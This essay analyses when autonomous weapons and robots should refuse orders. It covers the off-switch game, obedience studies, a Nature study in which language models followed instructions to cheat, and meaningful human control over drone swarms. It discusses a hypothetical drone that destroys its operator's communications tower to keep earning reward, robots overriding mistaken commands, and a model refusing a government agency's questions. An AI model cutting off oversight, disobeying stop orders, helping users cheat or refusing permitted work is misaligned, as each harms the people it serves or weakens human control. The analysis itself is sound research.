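Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, worked on refusal in ordinary conversation. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs credited Arkin with much of the initial work that brought the subject to public attention. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for a robot to check before it accepts an instruction:

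- **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
- **Social role:** the person giving the instruction has a role that obliges the robot to obey.
- **Permissibility:** the task breaks no rule about right and wrong.

A drone with an empty battery fails the second condition, but that is not a matter of conscience. The fourth and fifth conditions matter most for weapons. The fourth would let a drone reject a command from an enemy who has broken into the radio link, or from a corporal who lacks the authority to order a strike. The fifth would apply to the example of the clinic.

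In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot answered that there was no support ahead, and when the person repeated the command, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and, at the next command, walked off the edge.

The robot could not check the promise. Its rule against harming itself allowed exceptions, and a statement from an authorised person was enough to create one. An armed drone with the same logic might refuse to strike a warehouse because people could be inside, then strike it after a commander claimed the building was empty. If the commander was lying, the drone's initial refusal would not protect anyone inside. The drone would need its own evidence, such as a thermal image, or a second source that the commander doesn't control.

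Briggs and Scheutz presented the exchange as a proof of concept and planned more systematic tests. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that robots must be able to reject commands that could harm people, and that the wording of a rejection matters.

### The off-switch game

Designers could try to give a machine a reason to consult people instead of writing rules for every case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine has such a reason. Its robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

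Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The robot can't tell which value is correct, but a good judge can.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.
- Deferring to a person who approves everything is worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

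The robot should therefore defer to the good judge, but switch itself off rather than ask someone who approves everything. Most reviewers fall between the two. If a reviewer allows every good action and half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 4 = 2, which is still better than stopping. If the reviewer allows more than three-quarters of the bad ones, stopping is better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They explain that the person's decision gives the robot information, which doesn't help a robot that is already certain.

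The result is less comforting when the robot is confident and the person makes mistakes. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting immediately is worth 7. Deferring to a person who stops every bad action but also rejects a third of the good ones is worth only 6, so the robot has a reason to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But a weapon's software may be wrongly confident, and would then bypass the operator when human judgement was most needed. A drone should therefore have to obey a stop command regardless of what it calculates.

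The game also leaves out the disadvantages of waiting for an answer, and its only measure of success is what the person wants. If a commander wants to destroy a village, a robot that perfectly serves the commander's wishes has no reason to refuse. The game concerns machines that misunderstand people, but a machine that understands an unlawful order perfectly needs a standard other than the commander's wishes.

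### Colonel Hamilton's drone

A widely repeated story describes a machine that refuses to be stopped. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone trained with rewards for destroying air-defence missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, and the drone treated these refusals as obstacles. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Asia Times reported this as a simulation but noted Hamilton had stressed that it was hypothetical. Hamilton later clarified that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

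The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but its reasoning is sound. If the drone earns ten points per site and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten, it earns 70 points by obeying and 100 by cutting the link. If attacking the operator carries a penalty, destroying the tower becomes the next best way to cut the link. In the off-switch game's terms, the drone is certain that destroying sites is good, so it learns nothing from being told to stop.

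A designer can build a machine that disobeys only orders to fire, as Arkin's governor does, without also letting it disobey orders not to fire. Opponents of machine refusal sometimes cite stories like Hamilton's, but the drone in that story disobeyed an order not to fire.

### When obedience costs more than it protects

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes chooses badly. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, and may then disobey. If its model of the person is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and it does better whenever the person is fallible.

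The gain depends heavily on the robot having the right model of what matters to the person. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots given irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than fully obedient ones. Robots that lacked considerations that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

For example, a drone might have learned that its commander values speed, saving fuel and hitting targets, but have no concept of a hospital. When the commander orders a detour around one, the detour takes extra time and fuel and gains nothing the drone can measure, so the drone classifies the order as a mistake and flies straight over the hospital.

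Milli and colleagues suggest a test of whether a robot's model is adequate. The robot first obeys for a set number of rounds (ten in their simulation) while calculating what it would have done by itself after seeing only the first order. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

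That advice needs adapting for weapons, because disobeying an order to hold fire carries different risks from disobeying an order to fire. A drone that wrongly disobeys an order to hold fire may cause deaths that can't be undone, while one that wrongly declines to fire can often do so later. It seems right to make the drone obey every order to stop and let it question orders to shoot. An interceptor that protects a city is an exception, since people die if it declines to shoot down a real missile.

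### What people and language models did with dishonest instructions

Experiments can show whether machines refuse bad instructions without being specifically built to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a game in which people report ten die rolls and earn one cent for each point they report, so someone who always reports a six earns the most.

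In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to the language model GPT-4. A second game concerned tax, with cheating at the expense of the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the share of fully dishonest instructions that each carried out:

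| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Die rolls** | 42% | 93% |
| **Tax** | 26% | 61% |

Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time, so the people who refused to cheat weren't just careless. In a further test with die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four and may comply at different rates.

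The researchers also tried adding a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", but it had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll game. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. This suggests that "never fire within 300 metres of this clinic" would be more likely to make a machine refuse than "respect the laws of war". But a commander who wants to attack the clinic won't add that prohibition, so someone else has to put it where the commander can't delete it.

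People were also less honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine, especially when they could give it vague instructions. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write an exact rule for the machine, and only about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". An operator who gives a group of drones a goal instead of detailed instructions can similarly ask for a result without spelling out what it involves.

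These experiments don't measure how often a weapon would carry out an unlawful order. Lying for a few cents is very different from killing, and the human participants faced neither military discipline nor danger. Most drones also don't run on language models. A drone with an ordinary target-recognition program has no concept of an unlawful order, so it will carry out any order it can unless its designers have built in a limit. The experiments do support the modest conclusion that replacing people with machines can remove unplanned refusals that had benefited everyone.

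### The case for refusal and the objections

A machine that can refuse orders could replace some of the lost resistance. It applies the same rule at any hour, it isn't angry about a dead friend, and a commander can't threaten it with prison. Arkin and colleagues add that a robot has no right of self-defence, so it can put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. It can also record the order it refused.

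Some refusals wouldn't require moral judgement. In a scenario from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a formation of enemy tanks scatters before the drone swarm sent to attack it arrives. The drones could hold fire and report that they can't find the formation, which would only require comparing the order with what their cameras show.

The most serious practical objection is that the machine will make mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 strike orders are unlawful, and a machine refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders but also 5 per cent of lawful ones, it will correctly refuse 9 orders and wrongly refuse about 50. Since about five refusals out of six are mistakes, operators will learn to override them all, including the nine that were right. If nobody can override them, the army loses about 50 lawful strikes. Treating each refusal as a request for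 confirmation has a much smaller drawback, since reviewing all of them at 45 seconds each takes about 44 minutes.

The enemy can also exploit refusals. If drones never fire at vehicles marked with a red cross, soldiers may paint red crosses on their rocket launchers, even though this is a war crime. An enemy who can imitate the operator's stop command can halt an attack. Verifying the sender cryptographically helps against false commands but not against false markings. Armies already face this problem with human soldiers, who also hold fire at a red cross, but a soldier who sees a marked vehicle launch rockets may become suspicious, whereas a drone following a simple rule would continue to hold fire.

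Refusal can also disrupt a plan that depends on the attack. If infantry cross a field because drones are supposed to destroy the machine guns on the far side, a refusal halfway through may get them killed. A human subordinate who objects can usually explain why and suggest another way. Machines could make most refusals before launch by checking the order against their limits, so that the commander can change the plan before anyone crosses the field. That check won't cover things the drones discover on arrival, such as a clinic.

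Finally, it may be unclear whose order counts. Briggs and Scheutz's robot looks up a person's role, which works as long as everyone agrees on the roles. In the Algiers coup, the conscripts could decide to follow de Gaulle instead of the generals. Drones would have checked for an access code, which the generals might have had.

These objections are strong against a refusal that no one can override and that depends on difficult judgements about who is a civilian. They are much weaker against fixed limits and requests for confirmation, so these should be the main safeguards. An absolute refusal still makes sense only for an act that no lawful plan could require, such as firing on a country's own parliament.

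### Who writes the refusals

Arkin and colleagues assign "great responsibility" to the people who write the rules for a lethal machine and to those who translate them into code. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, showed how much governments and companies can disagree about who these people should be.

In February, Anthropic and the government disagreed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, for surveillance. Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits in its contract and publicly explained its concerns. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar contractors from using its products.

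Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the first, which rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a law covering risks from "any person", which the majority held does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

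The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington found that it had made the designation because the company refused to accept a contract term. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account from mid-November, Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling. A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force unless a court changes that ruling.

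The Washington ruling deals directly with machine refusal. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable, even though Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and the government no longer claimed the company could manipulate the model once deployed. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain operations.

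This reasoning groups two kinds of limit together. A contract term binds the customer, who can read it, negotiate, or buy elsewhere before any operation begins. A refusal that comes from training is part of the model's behaviour, and the customer may discover it only when the model refuses. The department's fear that lives would be lost applies mainly to trained refusals. The evidence also concerned a language model that didn't answer questions, and no weapon had refused to fire.

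The army and the developer each have a serious argument for deciding which orders a machine should refuse. An army answers to an elected government, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations the country may carry out. But the developer may know best where its model is unreliable, and companies are normally free to decline to sell a product for a particular use. If the army alone writes the rules, the commander who gives a bad order may also be able to delete the rule against it. A legislature could avoid both problems by fixing a short list of orders that a weapon must refuse and having independent testers check that it does. The commander and the manufacturer would both know the list before the first mission.

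### One objector in a group of machines

In a group that shares out its work, one drone's refusal may achieve as little as recalling one drone, because the others can auction its target again. If a drone refuses to strike the lorry because it has detected children, the next may approach from the other side, fail to detect them and attack. A refusal, like a recall, therefore has to remove the target from the group's list.

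The designers must then decide how many objections are enough. Suppose nine drones can see a target, and each independently objects to 2 per cent of lawful strikes and 60 per cent of unlawful ones.

| Objections needed to stop the strike | Lawful strikes stopped | Unlawful strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One (any member has a veto) | 17% | almost 100% |
| Two | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Five (a majority) | almost 0% | 73% |

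Requiring two objections looks best by far, but the calculation assumes that the drones make independent mistakes and all have a similar view. Drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If the software doesn't recognise a certain type of ambulance, all nine drones will miss it.

The opposite problem occurs when only one drone has the right view. If eight drones see the front of the lorry and the ninth sees the children behind it, a majority vote would overrule the ninth. So would a rule requiring at least two drones to object. Counting votes works poorly here because the drones have different information, rather than different assessments of the same information.

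Giving every drone a veto would save the children, but any faulty drone could then stop the whole group. A drone with mud on its lens might object to everything. An enemy who took over one drone could protect any target by making it object, whereas under majority rule the enemy would have to take over five.

A faulty drone in a group of nine can also tell four members that it objects and the other four that it doesn't, so that half of them attack and half turn away. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that, without unforgeable signatures on the messages, a group can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of its members are working correctly. A group of nine can therefore tolerate two such faulty drones, but not three.

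A better rule would let any drone briefly pause an attack on one target and require it to send its picture to the operator. The ninth drone could then save the children by itself, and the operator would soon spot the drone with mud on its lens, because its picture would show only mud. The group could ignore further objections from that drone until someone had checked it. If the picture can't get through, the drones have to follow the instructions people chose before launch for a lost link.

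## What the human must keep: control, command and responsibility

A drone that has lost its link can only follow instructions that people gave it earlier. Some writers think people have then lost control of the weapon, and that control is the one thing they must keep. Others think the human's job was always to set the purpose and limits, as a general does for troops who march out of radio range. The two groups disagree partly about weapons and partly about what "control" means.

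### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into international debate with a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts in 2014. The group argued that international law and military practice already assume people control when, where and how they use weapons, and the weapons' effects. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude someone who presses a button without knowing what will happen.

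States have not agreed on a definition, so several organisations have proposed their own. DiNapoli compares Article 36's definition with those of ICRAC, a group of academics who want to restrict military robots; CNAS, a Washington think tank; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Proposal | What people must know | Must they be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| **ICRAC (2014)** | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since the planning | Yes, they must be able to suspend or abort the attack rapidly |
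| **CNAS (2015)** | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful | No |
| **Article 36 (2016)** | Accurate information on the intended outcome, the technology and the context | Yes, in time to make a difference |
| **ICRC (2017)** | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they affect each other | Yes, under human supervision |

Three armed drones isolated by a jammer fail ICRAC's test because nobody can call them off. They could pass the CNAS test if the operator knew enough at launch and was properly trained, and the weapon was well tested.

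DiNapoli agrees with CNAS on this point. He argues that a duty to be able to intervene conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 countries use defensive weapons with some autonomy. Operators of some of these weapons may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot and can only stop the weapon from firing again. But such weapons mostly shoot at incoming missiles, so their use is weak evidence of how much control people need when the target could be a lorry or a bus with people inside.

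### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a definition that doesn't depend on anyone watching the machine. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if it came from their own way of deciding, and if that way of deciding would have responded to a good reason to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

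- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible because of their own role.

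*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on teams of people and drone swarms, divides tracking into two requirements. The system has to represent the world accurately enough, and it has to respond to people's values, purposes and changing instructions. A drone fails the first requirement if it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and the second if it recognises the bus but attacks anyway.

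Tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. A landmine that destroys an enemy tank was not tracking anybody's reasons, because it would also have exploded under a school bus. But a drone that nobody is watching could in principle meet both conditions if it reliably turned away from buses and the person who sent it understood how it worked.

The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A drone that perfectly follows a commander's wish to destroy a clinic is under the commander's control in the ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring *moral* reasons. Somebody then has to decide which reasons qualify. This is the same problem as deciding who writes the rules for a machine's refusals.

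### When the machines reassign a strike

Suppose a group of drones loses one and passes that drone's target, a lorry, to another, which will arrive later and with a bigger bomb than the operator approved.

Tracking requires that the second drone would have held back if a bus had pulled up. If its software doesn't check for buses, the strike fails this test even if no bus comes and the bomb destroys exactly what the operator wanted destroyed. A good result therefore doesn't prove that anyone was in control. Tracking is also a matter of degree. If the approval includes a latest time and a largest bomb, the group responds to those two reasons but not to a bus that arrives early.

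Tracing can fail even when every relevant fact is known to someone. The engineer who wrote the software knows that targets change hands, but has never heard of this lorry. The commander knows why the lorry matters, but may think that an approved plan is fixed. The operator has read the whole plan, but doesn't know that it can change. Longo would let an institution hold the necessary understanding, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a human being hold it. Their version seems better here, because the army can't use knowledge split among three people to save the bus.

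Before the operator approves a plan, the army could show them what the group will do if it loses a drone. For a group of three, that adds three lines to the plan. For a group of thirty, there are 30 ways to lose one drone, 435 ways to lose two and 4,060 ways to lose three. Nobody can read all of these, so the operator of a large group has to approve the rules for reassigning targets instead of the possible reassignments, which is closer to command than to control.

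### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to make this change deliberately. Under what they call meaningful human command, the human sets the intent, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission within those bounds.

Some critics of meaningful human control define it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, and they make several good arguments against it. Close supervision needs a steady communications link, which the enemy can jam. It also slows the machines down, and armies want them for their speed. The critics find it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then limit their autonomy so that a person can manage them. Finally, armies already assign responsibility through command.

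But these arguments are much stronger against ICRAC's kind of control than against tracking and tracing, which don't require a steady link. A group of drones that stayed within a commander's limits, and broke off when the reason for the attack disappeared, would be under meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. So Hepworth and colleagues have a strong case against close management, but not against control in general.

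The cautious ratings in their comparison of machines with mission command come from a 2020 paper by Robert Bunker for the Association of the United States Army. Their own ratings are more optimistic:

| What mission command asks of a subordinate | Can a machine do it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that runs in both directions | No | Still no |
| The same understanding of the problem as the commander | Partly | Yes, in the sense of "functional confidence" |
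| Acting on the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Following orders that state a result but no method | Partly | Yes |
| Taking the initiative with discipline | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

They base the changes on recent progress in AI, their review of the literature and a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle.

### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

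In the story, a soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter flight too dangerous. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

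The vehicle raises more dust than expected on dry ground, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, a delay it has the authority to accept. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but there is no radio contact, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches surgery.

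Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working as it should, and for an evacuation they are probably right. The vehicle was allowed three extra minutes on a one-hour journey and took just over four. Waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle relaxed a limit its commander had set, because it calculated that this served the commander's purpose.

Suppose an armed drone applies the same logic. It has orders to destroy a rocket launcher before minute 6, but it loses its link and treats minute 9 as acceptable because the purpose was to destroy the launcher. The limit may have been there because a school lets out at minute 7, and approval after the strike would not protect the children. A commander therefore has to mark which limits the machine may relax when it can't contact anyone, and for a weapon the safe assumption is that it may relax none of them.

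### Whether a machine can share an intent

A machine can store a statement of intent and choose actions that fit it. Hepworth and colleagues mostly mean this when they write that a machine can build "a functional model" of the mission. They don't claim that it understands the mission as a person would.

The difference matters when the written intent leaves something out. The captain at the ford holds fire because the people crossing are refugees, although the order mentioned only the enemy. The captain and the commander share a great deal that neither had to write down. Hepworth and colleagues propose giving the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the ethical, legal and doctrinal factors that shape a commander's decisions. These could cover an obvious case such as refugees. In less obvious cases, someone has to find out whether the machine has understood, and the paper concedes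 that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". The unqualified "Yes" for commander's intent therefore looks premature.

It is easier to give a machine initiative than discipline. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it give too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might think it has grown fond of the sergeant. From outside, such a quirk can also look like initiative. The supply vehicle's behaviour is harmless, but if an attack drone preferred familiar kinds of target for a similar reason, its operator might mistake this for good tactical sense.

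They also expect machines to divide a mission into parts and delegate the parts to other machines. A limit such as "Finish before minute 6" still works after the mission is divided, because it means the same to every drone. But a limit on a total can fail. If the commander allows at most two strikes near a clinic, and the group splits into three teams that each receive that rule, they could make six strikes there without any team breaking its orders. To enforce a limit on a total, someone, or some program, has to count for the whole group.

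### Directives given in advance

The term "meaningful human command" comes from Kate Devitt (2023), who used it for a more cautious proposal. She observes that people struggle to take responsibility for machines when many act in parallel, as in a swarm, when they act too fast, or when they act so slowly that the people watching stop paying attention. She proposes that people do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive".

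The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, the people responsible would consult experts and work through what the machines might do. A simulation would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, so that they could examine each decision, and would speed up an underwater drone on a long patrol. For a swarm, they would break its collective decisions into parts they could understand and study how it behaved in many different tests.

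This would suit the reassigned strike well. A directive could state that a target may pass to another drone only if the attack comes before a set time, uses no larger bomb, and follows a new picture showing that the road is clear. People would have hours rather than seconds to discuss these conditions, and their signatures would record who understood what, which helps with tracing. Hepworth and colleagues want a machine to improvise when it meets something new, but a directive could forbid the drones from attacking in any situation it doesn't cover.

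Simulations will miss some of those situations. A dangerous pattern that occurs in one mission out of 500 has a 14 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent simulated missions. Watching all 1,000 at five minutes each would take 83 hours, so software would have to pick out the unusual ones. The simulations also include only the kinds of surprise that somebody thought of.

The medical comparison also makes the proposal look better than it should. Patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas the people whom a weapon endangers have no part in writing its directive. If a patient's directive doesn't quite fit the illness, a doctor and a relative can discuss what the patient would have wanted, but a drone has only the text. Devitt presents a method and doesn't specify which actions a directive should prohibit.

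### Groups that nobody steers directly

A directive works best if people can describe in advance what the machines will do. Hälterlein thinks they can't do this with an emergent group. He argues that neither a supervisor on the loop nor programming beforehand can remove the risk of a wrong attack, because any small change may affect the whole group in ways nobody can be sure of.

Hälterlein describes how military thinkers have responded by giving up direct control and instead influencing the group through its rules or settings. If commanders interfere too little, the group may do something harmful, but if they interfere too much, they lose the adaptability they wanted or cause the behaviour they were trying to prevent. Hälterlein traces this outlook to the 1990s, when Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps manual on command and control, wrote that an organisation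 should keep "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'". Schmitt was writing about marines rather than machines, and marines would recognise a school if they came to one.

In this kind of command, the human becomes one node in a network that includes the machines. Hälterlein thinks the resulting control belongs to neither the human nor the machines alone, and that the usual idea of individual responsibility no longer fits it. He argues that the dangers multiply if lawyers examine only the human or only the weapon, and that they need new ways to govern the combination. This is a fair warning, but it gives little help to a court, which can't try a network as it would a person.

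John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, whose *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000) did much to interest the US military in swarming, were less willing to give up control. Hälterlein quotes them as saying that natural swarms lack "topsight", an overall view of the situation, and that in a military swarm someone must keep it. They were writing mainly about human troops.

Overseeing the group as a whole is easier than controlling each machine directly. A person who can't follow thirty drones may still be able to see on a map that three of them are about to attack near the same clinic. Reviewers who each judge one strike would miss this. The person needs reports from most of the group, and jamming can cut these off. Seeing the overall picture is useless without the authority to stop the attacks, so the job should go to a commander or to someone the commander must respond to.

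### DiNapoli's case for keeping control

DiNapoli wants armies to keep human control but stop asking where a person is in relation to "the loop". He defines human control as meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, by operating it, or by overseeing it. If they do less of one, they must do more of the others.

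He compares this to a father walking through a park with his own four-year-old and a neighbour's. At the road he relies on his own child to stop when told, because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the neighbour's child by the hand. Similarly, an army could give a thoroughly tested drone more freedom than an unfamiliar one.

DiNapoli thinks that testing can give people the understanding they need even if they can't explain how the software works. Johannes Kepler described how the planets move long before Isaac Newton explained why. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can control an opaque system. But an enemy, unlike a planet, will adapt by looking for conditions that the tests left out.

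For swarms, he accepts that an operator may be unable to oversee each drone in real time. He argues that she still has control if she quickly learns what the drones have done and can correct the group. He compares her to somebody making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control the individual kernels but can switch the oven off when they start to burn. If a group strikes every 20 seconds, the first strike is wrong, and she needs 70 seconds to find out and stop the rest, the group will make three more strikes before she stops it. This kind of oversight limits how long a mistake continues, but it doesn't protect the first people it harms.

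In practice, DiNapoli would permit many of the same weapons as Hepworth and colleagues, since neither requires a person to be able to stop each strike. They differ mainly on what counts as inadequate control. DiNapoli considers control an illusion if not even the developers understand how a system produces its results. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on certified limits and established military procedures, from which a commander can learn what the machine is permitted to do but can't necessarily predict its behavior.

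### Control as a working condition

Longo examines control through the operator's working conditions. Longo's report reviews existing arguments and focuses on disaster response, so it contains no measurements from combat. However, it comes from a Dutch project that develops swarms for both soldiers and emergency services.

Longo adopts four requirements for effective oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An army could check most of these on any night. An operator lacks the power if the stop order arrives after the explosion, and may lack the information if the display shows only coloured symbols. Even a conscientious operator has less self-control after twenty hours awake.

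Official procedures can weaken human control while appearing to strengthen it. A rule that a human must be accountable may become a box that the operator has to tick on the screen. The operator is then still formally responsible but has no practical way to interrupt, disagree or suggest another interpretation of the situation. Longo suggests that the screen should show conflicting evidence and make the operator's current role clear, and that the logs should record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome.

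One example is software that gives a swarm more autonomy when sensors, perhaps measuring brain activity or heart rate, suggest that the operator is overloaded. This may prevent mistakes, but the software would take over at the busiest moments, and the operator might not know when or why. If a wrong strike happened then, investigators would have to establish whether the operator or the software had made the decision. Longo also warns that operators who stop handling difficult cases may lose the judgement those cases require, and that models trained on typical users may misread a neurodivergent operator.

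For someone running a control room, Longo's approach is more useful than a general definition because it identifies things to fix. But it can't determine how many drones an army should send, or where. Those decisions belong to command, and if command gets them wrong, even a rested operator with an excellent screen may be supervising an attack that should never have started.

### The responsibility gap

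Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody could be held responsible for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmers can't foresee everything a learning machine will do, and may have warned that it could attack the wrong target. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted it. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act independently enough to weaken their commander's responsibility but can't bear it themselves.

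The argument is strongest for a machine that forms its own plans. A drone that searches a marked area for a listed model of tank is much more predictable, and the person who marked the area bears much of the responsibility for what it does. But a coordinating group of simple machines can still create part of the problem, because their simple decisions may combine into a harmful one.

Longo uses a more precise account by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps. If the reassigned drone kills the passengers of a bus, each gap would look like this:

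- **Culpability:** nobody did anything for which others could fairly blame them.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain to the families why that drone attacked at that moment.
- **Public accountability:** the government gives citizens no explanation.
- **Active responsibility:** before the attack, nobody had enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent it.

Good records would largely close the gap in explanation, if somebody publishes them. Closing the gap in active responsibility would do the most good, because it could save the passengers. An army can close that gap by giving a particular person the task, the time and the means. The gap in culpability may sometimes have to stay open. People can die in an accident without anyone deserving punishment, and punishing someone anyway would be a second injustice.

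That injustice is quite likely. Madeleine Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure that designers and managers helped to cause. Longo adds, citing Ben Green, that a rule requiring a human in the loop can shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

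An operator who gets two alerts at once and has 15 seconds to respond is easy to blame for a wrongful strike. The log will show that a human was supervising, although no human could have judged both attacks in time. Before blaming the operator, investigators should put several competent operators through the same 15 seconds and see how many stop the strike. If hardly any do, the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

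### Why command responsibility fits machines poorly

International criminal law can already hold commanders responsible for crimes that others carried out. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

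Command responsibility assumes human subordinates. It requires that a subordinate commit a crime, which a drone can't do because it has no criminal intent. Human units often give warning signs, such as threats against prisoners or earlier looting, whereas a group of drones may behave perfectly until an unusual combination of events occurs. The commander's duty to have offenders prosecuted doesn't apply to machines. The commander can ground a drone or have its software corrected, but this doesn't deter other drones.

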